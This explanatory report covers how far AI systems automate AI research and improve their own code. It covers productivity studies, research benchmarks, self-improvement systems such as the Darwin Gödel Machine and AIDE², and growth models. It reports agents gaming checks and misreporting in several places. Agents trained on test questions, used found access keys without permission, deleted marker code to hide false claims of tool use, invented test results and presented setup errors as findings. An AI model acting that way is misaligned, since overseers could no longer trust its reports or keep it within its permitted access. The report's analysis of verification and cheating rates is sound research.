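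Survey results also depend on who responds. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed answered its survey, and those who did may have had unusual experiences with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Separately, METR (2026) criticized the sample size of the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and how its questions were framed.

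Measuring only speed can occasionally understate the benefit of AI, because AI makes some valuable work possible that nobody would otherwise attempt. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes clearly had some value, but counting them as four years of output would overstate it, because Anthropic had never thought the job worth four years of an engineer's time.

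The second trial probably understated the gains and the survey probably overstated them, so the true gain for ordinary technical workers around the start of 2026 was likely between a few per cent and twofold. Staff at AI companies may gain more, since they use the strongest models before anyone else.

### From faster coding to faster research

Even a large gain in coding speeds up research by much less. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up as

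1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time that coding took and s is how many times faster it has become. Suppose one cycle of research, from an idea to a result, takes ten days, and coding takes four of them. If coding becomes eight times faster, those four days shrink to half a day and the cycle takes 6.5 days. It is then about 1.5 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the other six days would remain, so the cycle could never be more than 1.67 times as fast.

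Once coding takes only half a day, speeding it up further can save at most another half day. Shortening the other six days to four and a half would bring the cycle down to five days, half its original length. An agent that helps a little with everything else can therefore save more time than one that writes code instantly.

Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs the same mix of work as before. Researchers can change the mix when code takes less time to write, for example by testing three versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which is best. Kwa allows for this by using the Cobb–Douglas formula, which is standard in economics. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M, and coding took a share β of a researcher's time before AI, the researcher's output rises by a factor of M to the power β. With eight times as much code and β at one half, output rises by a factor of about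 2.8. With β at 40 per cent, as in the ten-day example, the factor is 2.3, compared with 1.5 under Amdahl's law.

Which formula is more accurate depends on whether extra code can replace other kinds of work. Kwa argues from the eightfold figure that either code can partly replace other work, or much of the new code adds little to the research. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half the time, researchers could at most double their useful code before the other work held them back, but Anthropic's engineers far more than doubled their code.

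Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI pads code by a similar amount at Anthropic, correcting for it with a central estimate would reduce the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. Some new code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. After allowing for these effects, he estimates that coding agents have raised the output of Anthropic's researchers about 2.5-fold, though some of his colleagues disagree. The effect on overall progress would be smaller, because research also needs computing power.

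### Where the delay has moved

OpenAI's researchers now spend less time waiting for other teams to help with broken experiments. They post fewer requests in one of the main support channels, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions.

Code review has become slower relative to the work around it. An engineer who used to write code for four hours a day and review colleagues' code for half an hour would spend four hours reviewing if everybody merged eight times as much and reviewers read at the same speed. Engineers can read less carefully, but then they may miss problems like the second copy of the weights, which no test on a small model would reveal. Kwa adds that code could become more bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it.

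Automated review relieves some of this pressure. Anthropic tested its reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. Human reviewers had missed those bugs, so the tool adds protection. But a model may overlook the same kinds of mistakes that it makes when writing code.

Researchers also have more experiments to choose from. At OpenAI, the number of experiments run by each active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though agents may not be the only cause, since the company's computing power had also grown. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. If agents can prepare ten experiments in a day but there are only enough chips to run three, someone has to pick the three, and a bad choice wastes computing power. Agents do little of this choosing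 so far. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text they produce, and people still set the research priorities.

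## How far AI can do the research itself

Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing methods and experiments, building the code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI has used this scheme to classify what its agents do.

AI systems are best at building and running experiments. They can also design experiments that raise a score someone else has chosen, but their inventions fell far short of a recent human one when Epoch AI compared them. They sometimes misread their results and report them too favourably, and they make very few of the research decisions.

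### Experiments with a fixed goal

The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper, given the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later.

Anthropic also gives each new Claude model the same optimization test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

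The 52-fold gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so Anthropic would not necessarily be able to train its real models that much faster. The comparison between models is more informative. The comparison with people covers at most a working day, and people tend to overtake agents when both have more time and money.

METR (2026) measures this pattern with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones. If agents kept their advantage at every budget, there would be no horizon, and AI research would count as automated by many definitions.

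METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, and AI companies have adopted some of their methods. According to METR (2026), AI agents had been credited with four recent records by April 2026.

METR interviewed two leading contestants and estimated that each 1 per cent improvement takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. It then gave agents up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the code. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speed-up of about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, while people had put about $250,000 of labour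 into the contest over two years.

The horizon depends heavily on how much it would cost people to make a 1 per cent improvement, which is uncertain. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120 if that cost were $1,000, and would be $14,400 if it were $10,000. METR tested agents working alone, so the result doesn't show how much they could help a person.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas, but described most of them as "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants, mostly different combinations of the same few settings. Its best idea was more substantial. After measuring where the time was going, the model rebuilt the software that feeds data to the chips. Other changes exploited the rules, for example by stopping training as soon as the score reached the target.

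METR attributes the low horizons to agents being able to find only some kinds of improvement. Running an agent again after it has found those yields little, even if the first run was cheaper than a person. This limit would also weaken the feedback loop, because a million copies of a model would add much less than a million researchers if the copies all found the same ideas.

Newer models have done better in a related contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by agents. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, took nearly nine days and cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82 per cent of the gap to the human record of 2,600. But these agents started well behind the human record, with more improvements left to find. Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8 per cent here, whereas it had gained only 1.5 per cent in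 METR's test, which started close to the best human work.

### Training a model from start to finish

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a larger part of the work. Each agent had ten hours on one chip to improve a small model's score on a benchmark. The model had only been through pre-training, and the agent had to find its own data, write the training code and choose the method. The full test combined four models with seven benchmarks.

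In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model to write code. The model initially scored zero. Claude collected about 203,000 examples and started training, but training timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38 per cent complete. With less than four hours left, Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. It then fixed a missing-file error that had prevented the test from running, and the model scored 28.7 per cent. A final round of training raised this to 37.3 per cent. Excluding the chip, the run cost $4.62.

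The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent across the full test, compared with 7.5 per cent for the untrained models and 51.1 per cent for the developers' own post-trained versions. Including a few worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained models' score to 18.1 per cent, so most of the agents' gain was available without any training.

AI agents can sometimes train a model to perform better on a single skill than the developer's own version. One agent trained a Google model to choose and call software functions with 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 67 per cent for Google's version. Google had used far more computing power, but it also had to make its model good at many things.

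Later agents have closed more of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for three of the four models. For one of them, Qwen3-4B, the untrained model scored 4.5 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol's version 36.5 per cent and the developer's version 44.8 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore closed about 79 per cent of the gap, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 4.6 across all four models. The real improvement could be smaller, because the 79 per cent figure comes from a single model.

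Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting models that someone else had already post-trained, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to detect cheating and gave those runs the untrained model's score. A company that relied on agents for this work would also need to catch such cheating, or it could mistake a worse model for a better one.

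### Inventing a method

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI agents designed every experiment themselves. They worked on an AI safety problem, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The study took the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, and scored each method by how much of that gap it recovered. If the two performances were 60 and 80 per cent, a method that brought the strong model to 70 per cent would recover half the gap.

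Two researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, and recovered 97 per cent. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as the two people, and their computing cost around $18,000.

This is the strongest published example of AI designing its own research, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring system, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A method that works only on the small models used to develop it would do little to speed up the loop.

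Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which examined whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the published method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 per cent of its gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. These early results come from a single comparison. The published method was a success selected from many ideas, so a typical researcher given the same task might also have fallen well short.

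### Analysing and reporting results

Agents can also take a project all the way to a finished paper. The best-known example is the AI Scientist, a system described in *Nature* in March 2026. Chan and colleagues recount that it generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops generally have lower standards for acceptance than the conferences that host them, and one accepted paper does not show how often such a system produces something useful.

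*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts by AI agents to take a machine-learning project from idea to paper. Three failed, and the fourth produced a paper for a conference that required AI first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

In one of the failed projects, the agent was supposed to combine two existing methods for planning ahead. When training proved slow, it treated the delay as an error and replaced the method with a simpler, more familiar one. The code worked, but it no longer tested the original idea. Agents also declared success when experiments had plainly failed. People stopped most of the failed experiments and toned down the claims in the successful paper.

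The agents in these projects used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Much better models have since replaced those two, but the newer models still make some of the same mistakes. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including planning research projects, and graded the results as they would an employee's. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities.

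In that October round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65 per cent of the grading criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. The models may have met the easier criteria, so the score does not mean that they could do 65 per cent of the job.

Hong tested six models in the November round, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82 per cent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. An automated researcher with that bias would struggle to correct itself, however many experiments it ran.

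### The companies' own milestones

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had reached the goal. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, identified GPT-6 Astra as the intern he had wanted.

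Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. OpenAI's announcement gives no threshold for success that an outsider could check.

The definition is also modest enough that OpenAI could meet it with unreliable agents. OpenAI's researchers still often had to step in to help the agents, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

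In figures published by Anthropic, Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. This is better evidence of automation than the share of code that models write, because it covers whole pieces of work. However, the company made the measurement itself, and some of the work may be work that nobody would have done by hand. If all of it had previously taken up 26 per cent of the staff's time and now took none, the staff would work about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The speed of the increase matters more than the current level, but five months is a short period from which to project a trend.

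### Proofs as evidence

AI has made its most impressive discoveries in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In November 2026 it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. A month earlier, an internal Anthropic model produced a proof that refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplified and strengthened that proof.

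In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses a new algorithm for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects a network. Its three human authors credit the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra and say they verified, simplified and clarified them. At AI companies, by contrast, people usually supply the ideas and models test them.

AI can therefore have ideas that experts had missed for decades, so a general lack of originality is unlikely to explain its weaker results in AI research. A better explanation is that results in AI research are harder to check than proofs. A proof is either right or wrong, and software can cheaply check each step of a formal one. In AI research, an apparent gain may be noise, as it was for two of the agents in METR's test, or it may disappear in a larger model. METR notes that testing a new pre-training method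 at full scale can cost millions of dollars.

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, yet it also mistook its own faulty setup for a discovery. Mathematical skill does not carry over evenly to programming either. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index but 164 on the software engineering version, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

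Little of this mathematics is directly useful for building AI. The most relevant result concerns matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the calculation in training a neural network. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices can be done in about *n*^2.25 operations but no fewer (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). The best earlier methods took about *n*^2.37, and the ordinary method takes *n*^3.

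The exponent describes only how the work grows as the matrices get larger. It leaves out a constant multiplier, which in earlier methods with low exponents was so large that they were useless at practical sizes. A lower exponent therefore does not by itself make training cheaper. Even ignoring that multiplier, the saving in Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper is tiny. One result lowers an exponent from 2 to 1.9992, which would save less than 2 per cent of the work for a billion numbers.

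Proofs could help indirectly, because companies train models on problems with checkable answers. It is much less clear whether the skill models gain this way extends to research with slow and noisy feedback.

### The dispute over research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic thinks people are better at this than AI for now.

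Anthropic tested a small part of this judgement using 129 research sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

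Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher went wrong, so it also tested 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well. There the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If both rates held generally and there were no ties, the researcher would have to go wrong about two-thirds of the time for a model to do equally well overall. Models are therefore more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement, provided the researcher can recognize the better suggestion.

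Those who expect AI to acquire taste point to this kind of improvement. Anthropic compares taste to explaining jokes, which models also did badly until they learned. Chan and colleagues say that in some situations AI systems can predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. Developers can also train models directly in research skills. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many post-training tasks that a computer can run and to use agents' attempts at them as training data.

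The case for a lasting gap is that models have little material from which to learn research judgement. Published papers rarely explain why an obvious approach failed. Trehan and Chopra cite two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found that models were overconfident in existing methods and blamed the lack of such explanations. The NanoGPT contestants whom METR interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and little of that experience appears in the code they submitted. AI companies could partly make up for this with records of their own failed experiments. But a decision about what to work on next year provides one lesson after a year, while a coding problem can provide thousands in a day. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce this kind of judgement.

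Anthropic also argues that AI research could speed up a great deal even if models never developed research taste, because people would spend nearly all their time setting direction while AI did the rest. If setting direction made up 5 per cent of the original work and everything else took no time, Amdahl's law would allow a 20-fold speed-up. However, people would then have to judge 20 times as many results, from systems that sometimes misreport them. Checking them could take up much of the time that automation saved.

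The evidence so far suggests that models can learn short-range judgement, such as what to try next when an experiment fails. There is hardly any evidence on whether they can learn to make choices that take months to prove right or wrong, such as which line of research should get a company's chips. Testing this would mean recording models' recommendations in advance and waiting to see how the projects turned out.

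## Systems that improve their own code or training

Several research groups have built systems that run automated experiments on their own code, or on the code and data behind AI models. In nearly all of these systems, a language model proposes a change, software tests and scores the changed version, and the system keeps the change if the score rises. The next proposal builds on the version it kept. A computer can repeat this hundreds of times in a few days.

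The algorithm can change anything that software can score, but not every improvement helps with the next round. A coding agent consists of a model and its scaffolding, the ordinary software that writes the model's prompts, runs its commands and manages its memory. Better scaffolding can make the agent better at proposing changes, while a faster training program can do so only after someone uses it to train a better model.

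| What the system changes | How this could help the next round |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding around a fixed model | Directly, if the improved agent proposes the next change |
| Code that trains or runs models | By freeing computing power |
| Training data | Only once a model trained on the data joins the work |
| A model's weights | Directly, if the retrained model proposes the next change |
| The procedure for proposing, testing and selecting changes | Directly, in every later round |

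*Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) counts a system as recursively self-improving only if it revises its own procedure for making changes. Anthropic's stricter definition requires the system to develop its whole successor.

### An agent that rewrites its scaffolding

More than 20 years ago, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that doing so would help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

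Their system starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score has dropped. Keeping weaker versions proved useful, as the best agent's ancestry included two drops in score.

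After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the system had raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 20 to 50 per cent. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other practical changes, later agents could replace part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and could try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. The language models, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed.

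The new scaffolding also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent. Improvements transferred less evenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored twice as high as the original on Polyglot, but the one evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every change. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the evolved agents were better at improving agents as well as at coding. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need less elaborate scaffolding on coding benchmarks, so this advantage may not last.

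### Faster code for training and running models

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that searches for better algorithms. Two Gemini models propose programs, automated tests score them, and the system stores programs and includes promising ones in later prompts. The models and tests stay fixed during a search. In one search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the system reached the successful program after 15 successive changes.

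AlphaEvolve sped up one of Gemini's kernels (small programs that perform a basic calculation on a chip) by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The kernel must have taken up only about 5 per cent of training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a kernel used in transformers, up to 32.5 per cent faster. A scheduling rule it found recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing power.

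These gains carried over from tests to Google's real systems and shortened the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on. But the feedback is weak, because training a model 1 per cent faster does little to make it better at finding the next improvement. The larger saving may be in engineers' time, since optimizing a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

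In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently, tried a simpler system called autoresearch. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days on a 630-line program that trains a small language model. The agent had one file to edit, one score to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. It found 20 useful changes, which also cut the training time of a larger model by 11 per cent.

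Karpathy's public project *nanochat* records how long it takes to train a model as capable as GPT-2 on eight chips. The record before autoresearch was 2.02 hours. The software company Apidog reports that two sets of changes from autoresearch cut this to 1.65 hours. If the first set saved 11 per cent, the second saved about 8 per cent more. Shortly before these changes, people had reduced the time by 27 per cent by switching to a different dataset.

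As Kahn points out, the agent was improving a much smaller model, not itself. Its changes may not help frontier models, and METR warns that tricks that work only at small scale probably won't transfer. The Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting a model's weights, did spread from the NanoGPT speedrun to large models such as Kimi K2, but people invented it.

Searches of this kind also seem to stop producing new ideas. After about 10,000 automated training runs on the speedrun, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at tuning settings and combining methods, but needed new human records to keep improving. Some agents spent hours adjusting the same settings.

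### A research agent that improves a research agent

The company Weco AI applied the algorithm to a research agent in a system called AIDE². *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent has a fixed budget to improve code on tasks such as training a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps the new version if it produces better results on data hidden from the research agent.

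In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites of a research agent and kept seven. The agent's average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years. Two more complete runs kept two and four rewrites.

The original agent almost always built on its highest-scoring solution, even when that approach had stopped improving. The final version divides its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. On two benchmarks, the summaries made the prompts about 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for new attempts.

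The final agent matched or beat Weco's production agent on four benchmarks that were not used to select it, including one on weather forecasting. On two of the four, however, the version from round 47 did better than the final version from round 85, so some of the later gains may have been specific to the selection tasks.

Weco's production agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, made all the changes to the research agent, which used Gemini 3 Flash. The improved research agents therefore never helped to find the next improvement. The models, tasks, budgets and selection rule stayed the same throughout the run.

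### Models that train on their own output

A model can also generate its own training material. The simplest way is to train it on its own correct solutions. *What Improves, Who Drives It* describes newer systems in which the model also writes the problems. In Absolute Zero, a model invents programming tasks and learns from solving them, while a computer runs the code to check the answers. In Self-Play SWE-RL, a model inserts bugs into real codebases and learns to repair them.

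R-Zero (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a model, one to write difficult maths problems and the other to solve them. After three rounds, a small Qwen3 model had gained about 6.5 points on maths tests and 7.5 points on tests of general reasoning, which it had not practised. The training method and the rule for marking answers stayed fixed. The rule treated the solver's most frequent answer as correct, but as the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent, so the solver trained on more and more mistakes. Running code to check the answers avoids this problem, but not every task can be checked this way.

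In February 2026 OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", meaning that staff had used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. This help was substantial, but it was the kind of work coding agents do for engineers, and the model did not design and train its successor in an automated loop. It would still count as recursive self-improvement under the programmer Simon Willison's (2026) definition, "when AI systems help train their successors".

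*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reported in July that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself. Jeff Clune, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine and has since co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, told Schlak that he saw about a 10 per cent chance of such a system within two years and 50 per cent within five.

### When only the score improves

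Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that verification is the real obstacle to autonomous systems. A system that cannot verify whether a change is good may fail in its first round, or it may appear to succeed because an agent can find ways to raise its score without doing the task better.

Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop a model from falsely claiming to have used its tools. The model sometimes wrote that it had run a test when it hadn't, and even invented the results. To catch this, the software inserted markers into the record whenever the model really used a tool. The checker detected a false claim when the model copied these markers into its own text. One agent achieved a perfect score after two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model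 could still make false claims, which the checker could no longer detect.

AIDE² produced a more encouraging result. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents write faster kernels, then checked whether the gains survived in real training programs. The original agent gamed the test in 55 per cent of cases and the final agent in 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for Weco's production agent. Scoring agents on hidden data may have helped, though the study cannot show which changes were responsible. One rewrite repaired a scoring script that crashed if any test failed. The repair was legitimate, but an agent that can edit its own scoring script could also use that access to cheat.

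When real improvements are rare, even a modest cheating rate can mean that most of the changes a system keeps are useless. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes, of which five are useful, and the grader accepts all five. If the agent cheats on 1 per cent of the other 95 and the grader catches none of these cheats, the system also keeps about one useless change. At 10 per cent it keeps nine or ten, about two-thirds of the total kept. At 55 per cent, the rate at which the original AIDE² agent gamed the kernel test, it keeps about 52, or 91 per cent of the total. A grader that caught nine out of ten cheats would reduce the 52 to about five, which would still equal the number of useful changes. Srikanth and colleagues measured the 55 per cent rate on kernels, not on rewrites of an agent, so the rate in a self-improvement loop could be higher or lower.

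A grader can also accept useless changes without any cheating, because scores vary by chance. Suppose an agent's true score is 70 and random error typically moves each measurement by about one point (a standard deviation of 1). If the system tries 100 rewrites that make no difference, the highest score will be about 72.5 on average. If the system then keeps that version and requires later ones to beat 72.5, a rewrite that raises the true score to 71 will pass only about 7 per cent of the time.

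Srikanth and colleagues warn that one such mistake can derail the rest of a run. Retesting the current best version on fresh tasks would correct its inflated score, but in AIDE² testing already costs much more than proposing changes.

Even if a fixed test is accurate, an agent's improvement slows or stalls once it has learned everything the test can distinguish, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). The researchers it describes let the tests evolve along with the agents, which gives the agents new challenges. The tests could then drift away from what people want to measure, so *What Improves, Who Drives It* recommends checking them against independent references.

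### Testing whether gains compound

A system can improve round after round without getting better at making improvements. To check whether it has become better at making them, *What Improves, Who Drives It* recommends comparing the original improver with the revised one. Both should start from the same system, have the same budget and be evaluated on independent tests. If the revised improver produces larger gains, the earlier improvements have made later ones easier.

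Weco ran this kind of comparison, which it called an ignition test. Three runs used the improved agent from round 47 to propose changes, and three used Weco's production agent. All six started from the same research agent and lasted 50 rounds. Final scores averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the production agent. The improved agent approached its final score in about 20 rounds instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs on each side too few for a conclusion. The main run also ended at 0.778, so the tasks may have left little room for improvement.

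According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco presented its system in July as the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works. The experiment shows that an automated system can improve a research agent, but not that the improved agent is better at making such improvements.

Other researchers have proposed scales for grading such claims. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level scale from researchers in China. At its lower levels, people still largely lead development. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) uses six levels, the highest of which requires an independent evaluator to verify the gains. The paper applied its scale to a simulated robot whose agent could change only the text given to its language model. The agent learned lessons that helped on later tasks, but repeated runs did not show that it had become better at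 improving itself. Its revised method also produced versions that touched the table in two test episodes, which failed a safety criterion set in advance. The original method's versions never touched the table.

The best evidence of compounding so far comes from MetaRSI-v1, a system that updates a model, its training data and its scaffolding, along with the policies that govern those updates. *What Improves, Who Drives It* compares the original improver with a revised one. The revised improver gained 7.2 points in the second round, compared with 4.9 for the original, and 26.2 points over five rounds, compared with 20.7. The comparison leaves out the computing used to revise the improver, so the advantage per unit of computing is smaller than it looks. Gains also shrank over the five rounds with both improvers.

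## When the loop speeds up and when it fades

MetaRSI-v1 became better at improving itself, but its gains shrank over five rounds. In any loop of this kind, each improvement makes the researchers more productive but also uses up one of the easier ideas. Progress speeds up if productivity grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and fades if it grows more slowly.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary company that has a fixed stock of chips and one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. The ideas in the first two papers double the efficiency of the company's software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to produce it. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and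 a half months. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The company needs two months for the first doubling, one and a half for the next and just over one for the third. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows fast enough to make up for it. If each doubling took twice as many papers as the one before, every doubling would take two months.

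### The growth equation

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to model the growth of whole economies. Chan and colleagues use this version:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which quality rises. The equation leaves out compute and data. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which shows how fast software improves relative to its current level:

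growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help at any one moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find.

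While people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies hire. Under full automation it depends on A, which closes the loop. If software improves by making automated researchers cheaper to run, research labour is proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k is a constant. Chan and colleagues assume the same for improvements that make models more capable instead of cheaper, although they call this assumption "potentially questionable". Putting kA in place of E gives

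growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β),

where c is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, r. When r is above 1, progress accelerates. When r is 1, software keeps doubling at regular intervals, and when r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. In Forethought's example, r is 0.63 when each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, and 1.71 when it takes one and a half times as many.

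### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues use an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. These values make r about 1.39. The exponent λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

The calculation assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, one estimate of how quickly algorithmic efficiency doubles today. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. Rounded up to nine, the doublings take about 17 months in total.

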